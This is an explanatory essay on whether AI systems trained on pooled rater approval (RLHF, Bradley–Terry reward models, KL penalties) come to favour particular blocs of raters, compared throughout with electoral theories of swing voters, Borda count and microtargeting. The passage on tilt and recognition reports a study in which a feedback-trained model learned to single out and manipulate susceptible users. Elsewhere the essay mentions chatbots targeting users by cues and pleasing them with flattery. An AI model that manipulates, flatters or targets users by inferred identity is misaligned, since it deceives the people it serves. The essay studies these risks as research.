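# Do AI systems trained on pooled approval learn to favour particular groups of raters?

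## How approval is pooled, and what favouring a group of raters would look like

Pooled approval is a single score that combines many people's judgements of an AI system's outputs without recording which group each judgement came from. Chatbot developers train their models to raise such scores, public leaderboards rank models by them, and social media companies order their feeds by similar measures, such as clicks and likes. The raters who supply the judgements may be paid annotators, ordinary users or visitors to a voting site. They often disagree, so a higher score may mean that the system pleased everybody slightly more, or that it pleased some raters a good deal while annoying others. The second case would resemble what candidates for office are often accused of, which is winning by courting some voters and ignoring the rest.

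### From judgements to a training signal

Raters most often see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook covering practice up to 2026, describes several settings for these comparisons. Paid annotators compare answers under detailed instructions. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies to choose between. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Many products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Some interfaces let annotators record how much better the chosen answer was, but developers usually keep only which answer won.

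*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI pooled raters' approval to train InstructGPT, using a method that developers of later chatbots extended. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to just one contractor each.

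The comparisons go into a reward model, a second AI model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much raters will like the answer. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into predictions about comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The training procedure uses the formula in reverse, finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one, the blunt answer scores about 0.4 higher.

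Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model itself to produce answers that score highly on the reward model. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model trained hard against it can drift into text that scores well and that nobody wanted. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models:

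objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In Lambert's account, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

When β is small, a modest majority among raters can produce near-uniform behaviour in the model, leaving the minority with little influence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that the best model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the blunt and the cautious answer equally often, and raters prefer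 the blunt one 60 to 40. The best model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

Training has grown more elaborate since InstructGPT, and by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of it. Much of the effort goes into tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where raters' preferences play no part. Human preferences still count where there is no right answer, such as which tone is kinder or which explanation is clearer. AI models now supply some of the judgements too, but outsiders do not know how many. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot check who the raters were.

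### What is lost without the rater's identity

The usual fitting procedure drops the label identifying which annotator made each judgement, as Raj points out in *PEBS* (2026). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the missing label as a case of "hidden context", information that affects the judgements but never reaches the reward model. They prove that a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the alternatives.

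Pooling choices loses information about the raters, which is easiest to see in a tie. Suppose raters split 50–50 between two answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that three different populations could produce the same data. Every rater might choose as if by coin toss. Half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or nobody might have a preference, but the interface made them pick. As long as the choices are anonymous and forced, no amount of data can distinguish these populations.

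Asking each rater the same question twice helps tell the three populations apart. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three, but a rater with a firm preference gives the same answer both times, while a coin-tosser switches half the time. An option to abstain then identifies the people who never had a preference. The proof assumes that the second answer depends only on the rater's tastes, not on memory of the first. A real study would have to arrange this, perhaps by spacing the questions out. For most comparisons, InstructGPT's data include only one contractor's answer, so nobody can even tell which prompts divided people, a limitation that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

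For a single pair of answers, unanimity among annotators produces a large gap in score and an even split produces none. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, therefore seems to go too far in writing that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. But the gap cannot show whether a 70–30 result came from two camps of that size or from a population in which everyone leans the same way 70% of the time. Only the first population contains a dissatisfied minority.

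Shirali and colleagues show that it is impossible to learn the average reward across different types of user from anonymous comparisons, because mild and strong preferences can leave the same record. They also find that knowing only that two judgements came from the same person is enough to improve on the standard method.

### Blocs, and three ways to gain approval

A voting bloc here is a set of raters who tend to prefer the same outputs. People who like long answers form a bloc, for example, even if they differ in age, nationality and political party and don't know of one another. There is some evidence that demographic labels are a poor guide to how raters differ. Raj analysed PRISM, a public dataset of about 1,500 raters, and tested six of their characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. Only gender had a detectable effect after correction for multiple tests,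 and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one of the quantities measured. But those quantities describe how people use a 0–100 rating scale (how generous they are, how much they spread their scores), not which answers they like, so the result gives some reason to doubt that blocs are demographic groups but doesn't settle the question.

Suppose bloc A has 70% of the raters and bloc B has 30%, and half of each bloc approves of a chatbot. Its developer then trains it on pooled approval, which rises to 60%. This could have happened in at least three ways.

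The chatbot might have gained broad appeal, meaning that its answers changed in the same way for everyone and approval rose in every group. Making fewer factual errors would probably have this effect. In this case, approval rises to 60% in both blocs.

The chatbot might instead have favoured bloc A. Favouring a bloc means giving everyone the same kind of answer, one that suits that bloc better than the others. Suppose the chatbot has become chattier, which A enjoys and B finds tiresome. Approval rises to 66% in A and falls to 46% in B, so pooled approval is 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%.

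The chatbot might instead have turned to targeting, giving users different answers according to cues about who they are. Users who write like members of A get chatty replies, and users who write like members of B get terse ones. Approval rises to 60% in both blocs, but neither bloc sees the answers that raised approval in the other.

| | Approval in A (70%) | Approval in B (30%) | Pooled approval | Same answers for everyone? |
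|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Broad appeal | 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Favouring A | 66% | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Targeting | 60% | 60% | 60% | No |

A developer who looks only at pooled approval will see three equally successful results. Reporting approval by bloc reveals the favouring, because A's group gain (the change in its approval from before training to after) is 16 points and B's is minus 4. It doesn't distinguish broad appeal from targeting, because their figures are identical. To detect targeting, someone has to ask the same question with different cues about the user and check whether the answer changes.

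Real cases will be less clear-cut. If A rose to 63% and B to 53%, the pooled figure would again be 60%, but approval would have risen in both blocs, and much more in A. That could reflect a mixture of broad appeal and favouring, though a group whose approval was already very high also has less room to gain. Comparing the wrong groups can hide favouring altogether. If men and women each divide 70–30 between the two blocs, a report of approval by gender will show 60% for both, even while approval falls in B.

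Meta's experiment with heart clicks shows how little we can conclude from a rise in pooled approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users did this for roughly 0.1% of messages. The model predicts the probability directly because a single click involves no comparison. They then trained a chatbot partly on that prediction and tested it on live traffic. The most strongly optimized version got 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone was more cheerful, and it said goodbye more often because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

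The published results don't show which kinds of users gave the extra hearts. They break the increase down by use, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone may have pleased nearly everyone, or it may equally have pleased people who already tended to click hearts and irritated people who didn't. That irritation would barely show in the results, because people who never leave hearts have none to withdraw. The system could also have learned to target particular users, since the reward model took in up to ten turns of conversation, which could easily contain cues about the user.

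### Changing the cues

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) ran a simple test that changes the cues. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and gave each to two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, under eight stated identities that combined age, gender and whether the user was US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", when the user claimed to be a younger man.

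The choice of cue matters a great deal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement, and measured how far each cue moved the answers from those given without one. The shifts for Black and White users were almost the same when the type of cue was held fixed, with a correlation of about 0.98, but shifts for the same group under different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and others suggested the reverse.

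An auditor who varies only first names could therefore miss targeting that a change of dialect would reveal, or find a difference that doesn't appear with any other cue. Even a difference that appears across cues does not show that training on approval caused it. To show that, the auditor would need to run the same test on the model from before that training, which neither of these studies did.

### Tilt and recognition

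A model can favour a group of raters without any information about groups. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of them would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often to everyone, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need the money. This happens only because high-income families supplied most of the feedback. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer reward models, also starts from the observation that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. The larger group need not be favoured in every case, since in theories of elections a smaller group can have more influence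 if its votes are easier to sway.

To target a bloc of raters, a model must also detect a feature of the conversation that correlates with membership and vary its answer accordingly. Training on feedback can produce this behaviour. In the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a model learned to single out susceptible users from contextual cues. But a model can also answer users differently without having recognised a group. Tonneau and colleagues attribute part of the variation they found to the language that accompanies a cue. A question written in dialect is worded differently from its standard version, and the wording can change the answer whether or not the model has inferred anything about the writer.

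Here, "courting a bloc" describes which answers a system gives and whose approval they win. It does not imply intent by the model or its developer. The admissions chatbot courts high-income customers in this sense, although its reward model never received data on anyone's income.

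## Candidates who seek votes: which groups electoral theory says they favour

Economists and political scientists have asked since the 1950s which voters a candidate should court, and their answers conflict. In some models, both candidates cater to the voter in the middle. In others, they favour the people who switch sides most easily, their own loyal supporters, or an arbitrary minority. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions, such as whether the same policy applies to everyone and whether candidates can make promises in private. These two assumptions also distinguish a chatbot that favours a bloc from one that targets users.

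### The median voter

The best-known answer comes from Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In his model, two candidates each choose a point on a line, say from low public spending to high, and every voter backs the candidate whose point is nearer to their own ideal. The median voter has half the electorate on either side. A candidate at the median voter's ideal point beats a rival at any other point, so both candidates end up there. No other arrangement is stable, according to *Spatial models of political competition*, an overview of such models, because either candidate could gain votes by moving closer to the other.

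Suppose bloc A has 70% of the voters and wants the policy at 0, while bloc B has 30% and wants it at 1. The median voter belongs to A, so both candidates promise 0. B gets nothing, even if it cares much more about the issue, because A's voters react to the slightest difference between the candidates. A candidate who offered 0.01 to please B would lose every vote in A to a rival at 0.

Majorities can therefore make everyone else much worse off. In the lecture notes *Political Economics II*, Persson (2020) gives the example of public services funded by an income tax. The median voter usually earns less than the average, so they pay a below-average share of the tax and vote for more spending than would maximise voters' total welfare.

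The median result does not hold when candidates can divide money among voters as they please. Suppose one candidate proposes dividing a budget among 101 voters in some way. The rival can take a little from one voter, spread it over the other 100, and win by 100 votes to 1. The first candidate can then do the same to the rival's proposal, and so on without end. Persson recalls that theorists once thought this problem fatal to the whole enterprise.

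### Swing voters

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) offered a solution in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*. In their model, voters also care about things that candidates cannot change during a campaign, such as party loyalty or a politician's personality. Candidates know roughly how these attachments vary within each group, but not what any one voter feels. A slightly better offer wins over only voters who were nearly indifferent, so votes shift gradually instead of all at once.

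Persson's version is the easiest to calculate with. If neither candidate has a head start in a group, a candidate's vote share in that group is

1/2 + φ × (group's utility from this candidate's policy − its utility from the rival's)

The number φ is the density of swing voters, or the group's responsiveness. With φ at 0.5, an improvement worth 0.1 units of utility wins over 5% of the group. With φ at 2, the same improvement wins over 20%. To get the total vote, the candidate multiplies each group's share by the group's size and adds them up. The rival's policy is outside the candidate's control, so the best policy is the one that maximises

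sum over groups of (size × φ × utility)

When a policy applies to everyone, each group's weight is proportional to its size times its responsiveness. Both candidates solve the same problem, so they choose the same policy.

Suppose A has a responsiveness of 0.5 and B has 2, and a voter's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. If both candidates stand at 0.3, they split the vote evenly. If one then moves to 0.4, each member of A is worse off by 0.07, so the candidate loses 3.5% of A, or about 2.5% of the electorate. Each member of B is better off by 0.13, so the candidate gains 26% of B, or 7.8% of the electorate. The candidate's vote share rises by more than 5 points, even though the move leaves 70% of voters worse off.

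Candidates stop moving when the votes they would gain from one bloc equal the votes they would lose from the other. A's weight is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and B's is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so both candidates settle at 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63, nearer to the minority's ideal than to the majority's. If the blocs were equally responsive, the policy would be 0.3, which also maximises total welfare in this example. Under the median-voter model, the policy would be 0, the majority's ideal.

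A's size still matters. If φ is constant across each group's range of attachments, as Persson assumes, a candidate who abandoned B and moved from 0.63 to 0 would lose all of B's support, which is 15% of the electorate, and gain 14% from A. If A's majority were slightly larger, the move would gain more votes than it lost.

The result changes again if the candidates divide a budget and can give each group a different amount. Lindbeck and Weibull show that, in equilibrium, the extra utility from one more unit of money, multiplied by responsiveness, must be the same for every group. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of what a voter receives adds the same utility, and voters have no other income. Then the amount per person is proportional to responsiveness, so each member of B gets four times as much as each member of A. If the budget averages €100 per person, each member of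 B gets about €211 and each member of A about €53.

Group size doesn't affect this ratio because, as Persson explains, a larger group brings more votes but costs proportionately more to please. If B shrank from 30% of the electorate to 3%, each of its members would still receive four times as much of the divisible budget as a member of A. But the shared policy, which applies to everyone, would move away from B's preferred position, from 0.63 to 0.11.

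Responsiveness can also have different causes. B's votes may move easily because B cares a great deal about this policy or because it cares little about parties. Either would produce the same φ, and a candidate who wants votes has no reason to find out which is true. Favouring B may be good for the electorate as a whole if B cares more about the policy, but if B is only less loyal to a party, A loses out because it is more loyal.

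Which voters are responsive depends partly on whether everyone votes. If everyone does, and poor voters lean towards one party and rich voters towards the other, Lindbeck and Weibull find that both parties favour middle-income earners so much that this group ends up with the highest net incomes. If people who see little difference between the parties stay at home, the parties instead favour voters who already lean one way and are unsure whether to vote. Feedback buttons may work similarly. Most chatbot users never click, and the users who could raise a chatbot's score are those whom a slightly different answer would prompt to click.

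### Loyal supporters

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether parties concentrate on swing voters. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in 1986 that cautious candidates would favour their core supporters. A party knows these supporters well and can predict how they will respond to a promise, so spending on them is less risky than spending on voters it knows less well. Later work added that loyal supporters who feel neglected may stay at home even if they don't defect.

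Dixit and Londregan derive both outcomes from one model in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics* (1994 working paper, published in a journal in 1996). If the parties are equally good at delivering benefits to every group, both court the groups whose votes respond most readily to benefits. If each party is better at delivering benefits to its own supporters, perhaps because it knows what they need and whom to pay, each may favour its core. Even then, a party sometimes does better by taxing its core and spending the proceeds on other voters.

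Which groups candidates favour also depends on what the candidates are trying to maximise. Lindbeck and Weibull compare parties that want as many votes as possible with parties that only want the best chance of winning. If one party is ahead, aiming for the best chance of winning shifts benefits towards that party's sympathisers. A vote changes the result only if the other votes tie, and a tie is more likely when the voter left out of the count supports the leading party. In the textbook chapter *Distributive politics*, Osborne (2025) likewise reports that candidates in simple examples promise more wealth to citizens whose votes are more likely to be decisive.

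Being easy to sway can even expose voters to repression. In the model in *The Real Swing Voter's Curse* (Robinson and Torvik, 2009), utility is linear in money, and competing politicians give everything to the swing voters. That is expensive, so an incumbent who controls the police may prefer to keep those voters from the polls. With the model's three equal-sized groups, this is worthwhile only if the swing voters are more than twice as responsive as everyone else and repression is cheap enough.

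Gentler ways of changing the electorate also move the outcome. The chapter *Money in electoral competition* returns to candidates on a line and adds an interest group that can persuade non-voters to vote. Suppose half the citizens vote, and both voters and non-voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Recruiting non-voters at random leaves the median voter at 0.5. Recruiting only the rightmost third of non-voters moves the median to 0.67 without changing anyone's views, and both candidates move there too.

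### Favoured minorities

Candidates may create favoured groups even when all voters are alike. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) models an election in which voters have no party loyalties or other relevant differences. Each candidate can offer different voters different amounts of money, averaging 1 per voter, and each voter chooses the candidate who offers them more.

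A candidate who offers every voter the same amount can be beaten by a rival with the same budget. If the first offers 1 to everybody, the rival can offer 1.1 to 90% of the voters and 0.1 to the rest, and take 90% of the vote. With two candidates, the equilibrium is for each to spread offers evenly between 0 and 2 and assign them to voters at random. An offer's chance of beating the other candidate's is then proportional to its size, so only the average offer matters. The budget fixes that average, so no other plan has a higher expected vote share. Some voters end up with almost nothing and others with nearly twice an equal share.

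How far candidates go in this direction depends on the voting rule. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) builds on Cox's measure of the largest bloc that all the candidates can safely neglect when voters take every candidate equally seriously. When each voter names one favourite, this threshold is 1 divided by the number of candidates. Suppose four of five candidates court the same majority and the fifth courts a bloc of 21%. The fifth wins with 21% of the vote, because the other four share the remaining 79% and get just under 20% each.

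The threshold is one half under both Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates, and approval voting, in which they may back as many as they like. Under Borda count, the candidate who appeals only to the 21% comes last in everybody else's ranking and loses badly.

The voting rule also affects whether candidates offer something that benefits everyone. In Myerson's model, the winner can either hand out a budget worth €1 per voter or spend it on a public good worth €B to each voter. With five candidates and one vote per voter, the candidates can all settle on the public good only if B is more than 5. Under Borda count or approval voting, B need only be more than 2.

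These results bear on AI because a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, and a thumbs-up button resembles approval voting. Both should reward broad appeal more than a contest in which each rater names a single favourite among many models. But they protect minorities less, because every candidate can ignore a bloc of up to half the voters. A minority had more influence in the swing-voter result, where 30% of the electorate pulled the policy most of the way towards its own ideal, because Myerson's voters have no other attachments and so a majority's votes respond as sharply as a minority's.

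### Private messages

A candidate who publicly promises B something may lose votes in A. Microtargeting, sending different messages to different voters based on data about them, can avoid that loss. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Titova (2024) works out when microtargeting wins elections that a public campaign would lose.

In Titova's model, policies run from −1 to 1 and the status quo is 0. A challenger has a policy that voters don't know, and may describe it vaguely but may not lie. If the policy is 0.1, the challenger can say that it is between −0.4 and 0.2, but not that it is below 0. The challenger needs the votes of two groups, one whose ideal policy is −0.2 and another whose ideal is 0.4. No public message can win over both, because if all voters share the same beliefs about the policy and the group on the left prefers it to the status quo, the group on the right won't.

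Private messages avoid this problem. The challenger tells the left-leaning group whenever the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells the right-leaning group whenever it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range includes just enough policies the group likes to make it willing to risk voting for the challenger. Both groups vote for the challenger when the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time if every policy from −1 to 1 was equally likely to begin with.

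More polarised voters are easier to fool. If the right-leaning group's ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 34%, because voters who dislike the status quo more will accept a riskier alternative. Titova's remedy is to publish every advertisement, so that all voters have the same information.

The model applies only under narrow conditions. It assumes that only the challenger targets messages, that each voter considers the message they received and not what others may have heard, and that messages don't leak. Targeting also doesn't help a challenger who could win with voters on one side alone.

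Targeting benefits differs from targeting messages and can help the people who most need the benefits. *Should Politicians be Informed?* (Senkov and Samsonov, 2023) compares politicians who can choose which voters get a local public good with politicians who can choose only how much to provide. In the model, poorer voters value the good more. When the budget is small or the good is very valuable, the winner uses voter data to direct the good to poorer voters, and welfare rises. When the budget is large, politicians can use the same data to spend on a narrow group of swing voters and ignore everyone else.

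### Experiments on targeted messages

Targeting also requires guessing correctly who somebody is. If a wrong guess loses as much goodwill as a right one gains, a campaign benefits only when it is right more than half the time. Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner studied this problem in survey experiments, published in 2013 as *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, that compared appeals to particular groups with more general ones. Group members rarely preferred the appeal to their own group, and people outside it penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains.

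Better data may make targeting more likely to work. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues first measured how well various advertisements about a policy worked on different kinds of people. They then used machine learning to choose an advertisement for each new participant. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, this method was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the two simpler strategies they tested. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of two policies, and choosing by more than one personal characteristic did not detectably improve the results.

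Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each person, but so far this has not clearly made the messages more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, some of them tailored to the reader's demographic and political details. The targeted messages raised support by 4.8 percentage points and the untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

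Results on personalised persuasion in live conversations are mixed. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those details, its lead was not statistically significant. A much larger study from the same year, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Hackenburg and colleagues, covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51% and changes to its instructions increased it by up to 27%, while personalisation made much less difference.

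These experiments suggest that a good general message achieves most of what targeting could. However, they measured changes in political opinion, not whether people liked an answer. A chatbot may be able to learn a good deal from a few turns of conversation about whether a user enjoys compliments, even if a reader's age and party are little help in predicting which argument will persuade them. Most of the experiments also gave the model a list of facts about the reader, whereas a chatbot trained on approval gets repeated feedback on which styles work with which users. No campaign has had such feedback on a comparable scale.

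### From voters to raters

| In an election | In AI training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | A voter has one ballot. A rater may judge thousands of answers, and most users judge none. |
| Candidate | Model in training | Candidates can anticipate reactions and choose a strategy. Training adjusts a model after the scores come in. |
| Platform | The kind of answer everyone gets | Everyone lives under the winner's platform. A dissatisfied user can try another chatbot. |
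| Private campaign message | An answer that varies with the user | The message describes a policy. The answer is itself what the user wanted. |
| Voter file | Cues about the user | A campaign's file holds names and records. A model may have only the user's wording. |
| Swing voters | Raters whose choices change easily | Party loyalty holds voters in place. Raters who compare anonymous answers have no party to be loyal to. |

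The most important mismatch between candidates and chatbots concerns private messages. Winning candidates can carry out only one policy, whatever they promised, so Titova's challenger has to mislead somebody. A chatbot can give different people different things. In the example with ideals at 0 and 1, it could give A's members 0 and B's members 1, and each would get exactly what they wanted. Any harm would have to come from elsewhere, for instance if users approve of flattery or if the chatbot is wrong about who they are.

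Improving a chatbot can also resemble dividing a budget, even if the chatbot uses no cues about identity. Programmers and novelists ask different questions, and a developer with limited time must decide which to work on. Working on one group's questions need not make the other group's answers worse, so a small, responsive group might do very well, as it does when candidates divide money.

In the formula, voters are highly responsive when little besides the policy affects their vote. The term "swing voter" can therefore mislead when applied to raters, because it suggests someone who can't decide. The equivalent rater reliably picks, say, the chattier of two answers, even when the difference is small and the other answer has better examples. A rater who weighs ten qualities at once, or clicks almost at random, responds much less to chattiness. If the swing-voter model holds for raters, a minority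 with a strong taste for one feature could influence a chatbot's style more than a majority that mildly dislikes it.

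## Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons: when the majority wins and when it does not

In RLHF, a minority of raters can outweigh a majority, depending on how developers turn comparisons into scores and scores into answers. The fitted reward model can give the highest score to the answer that a minority prefers. Reinforcement learning can then train the AI to give nearly every user that answer, even if its lead in score is narrow.

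### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a reward model scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the pool when a random rater judges. The theorem assumes that raters supply unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

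The proof starts with the number of wins the Bradley–Terry model predicts for an answer with score s, which is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(c − s)) over the scores c of all the answers in the pool. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, because if a prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. (Each answer also ties with itself, which adds one half to both totals.) The formula is the same for every answer, and a higher score always gives more predicted wins, so of any two answers, the one with more actual wins must have the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ordering also holds when the fit includes a penalty on large scores.

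Real reward models are less flexible because they are neural networks, which tend to give similar answers similar scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result needs unrestricted scores, and that a reward model that is linear in an answer's features cannot reproduce Borda count. In a small synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, ordinary fitted scores agreed closely with Borda count. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective can amount to a particular voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

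Borda count does not measure how strongly raters feel about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the answer's average percentile in the raters' own rankings of the pool. A rater who finds an answer disastrous therefore lowers its score no more than one who finds it slightly worse than the rest, because both rank it last. This is why the low-income students in their admissions example lose out.

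A rater's responsiveness here is the number of other answers that an answer overtakes in that rater's ranking when it is changed slightly. How strongly a rater feels therefore matters only when it changes how they order the answers.

### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the larger bloc loses. Three of five raters rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

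| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Blue against red | Blue wins 3–2 |
| Red against green | Red wins 5–0 |
| Blue against green | Blue wins 3–2 |

Red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest score although three of the five raters like blue best. Red leads because all five raters prefer it to green, while the two who like red best prefer green to blue. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts red 0.31 above blue, which implies that red should beat blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of the raters prefer red to blue.

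A candidate who wanted the largest expected vote share against an opponent drawn at random from the other two colours would also choose red. Red would get 40% against blue and 100% against green, an average of 70%, while blue would get 60% against either. In general, an option's Borda count is its expected vote share against an opponent drawn from the comparison pool, so the option with the highest count is the best choice for such a candidate. In Downs's model, however, the rival can choose a position too. Red is then a poor choice because the rival can choose blue and win, whereas blue is safe because it beats both other colours.

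The winner therefore depends on what else is in the pool. Without green, blue beats red 3–2. Even with green present, blue scores higher than red if red–green and blue–green comparisons are each less than half as common as red–blue comparisons. Developers control the mix of comparisons, often by having their own model write the answers that raters compare. Leaderboards that use the same formula also depend on the pool, which for them consists of rival models.

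The choice of which pairs of answers raters compare can leave users worse off. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average utility that any model could give users with the average utility that a training method gives them in the worst case. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the ratio of the first to the second can grow exponentially with how sharply raters distinguish between answers, or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs. These worst-case results don't measure how much a typical chatbot's users lose.

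Raters could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 votes to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, although a paid annotator would need to know other people's tastes fairly well to benefit from it.

Whether red's victory is a fault is debatable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a model should give the answer that most people like best. But red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two raters out of five. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one answer has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. A blander answer has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and a third has a value of 2 for everyone. The first answer beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but the bland one has the highest Borda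 count because it beats the third with 90%. The example supports compromise in that the bland answer gives every rater something, but counts against it in that the bland answer's average value is only 2.8, compared with 6 for the first.

### When the majority does win

With only two answers in the pool, Borda count is a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more answers, the majority still wins every comparison if each rater's departures from the average opinion are just noise, meaning that they are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Voting blocs violate that condition, because someone who likes one chatty answer will probably like other chatty answers.

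Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF respects majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the result assumes that a single person judges each comparison. That assumption helps because, when every pair has one verdict and the verdicts fit a consistent ranking, counting wins reproduces that ranking. The top answer wins all its comparisons, the next loses only one, and so on.

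Developers often collect data this way, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But the "majority" in each comparison is then whoever judged it. In the colour example, a randomly chosen rater would pick red over blue 40% of the time. A reward model generalises across thousands of similar prompts judged by different people, so the split among raters reappears across those prompts. The result gives good reason to think the scores match the recorded labels, but much less reason to think they match what most raters want.

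*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) raises a different objection, that majority rule has no clear equivalent for a reward model because the model scores many answers rather than choosing one. This is true of the reward model alone, but a chatbot trained on its scores can end up giving one answer almost every time.

### How training enlarges a lead

The KL penalty determines how much a lead in score matters. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best model under the RLHF objective in a few lines. Moving a little probability to an answer gains that answer's reward and costs β × (log(new probability / starting probability) + 1). At the optimum, no such move can help, so the gain minus the cost must be equal for all answers. It follows that

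probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and a share p of raters prefers the first. The fitted scores then differ by log(p / (1 − p)), so the trained model's odds of giving the first answer are (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). For a 60–40 split, the odds are 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power) when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's preferred answer for this and other splits.

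| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

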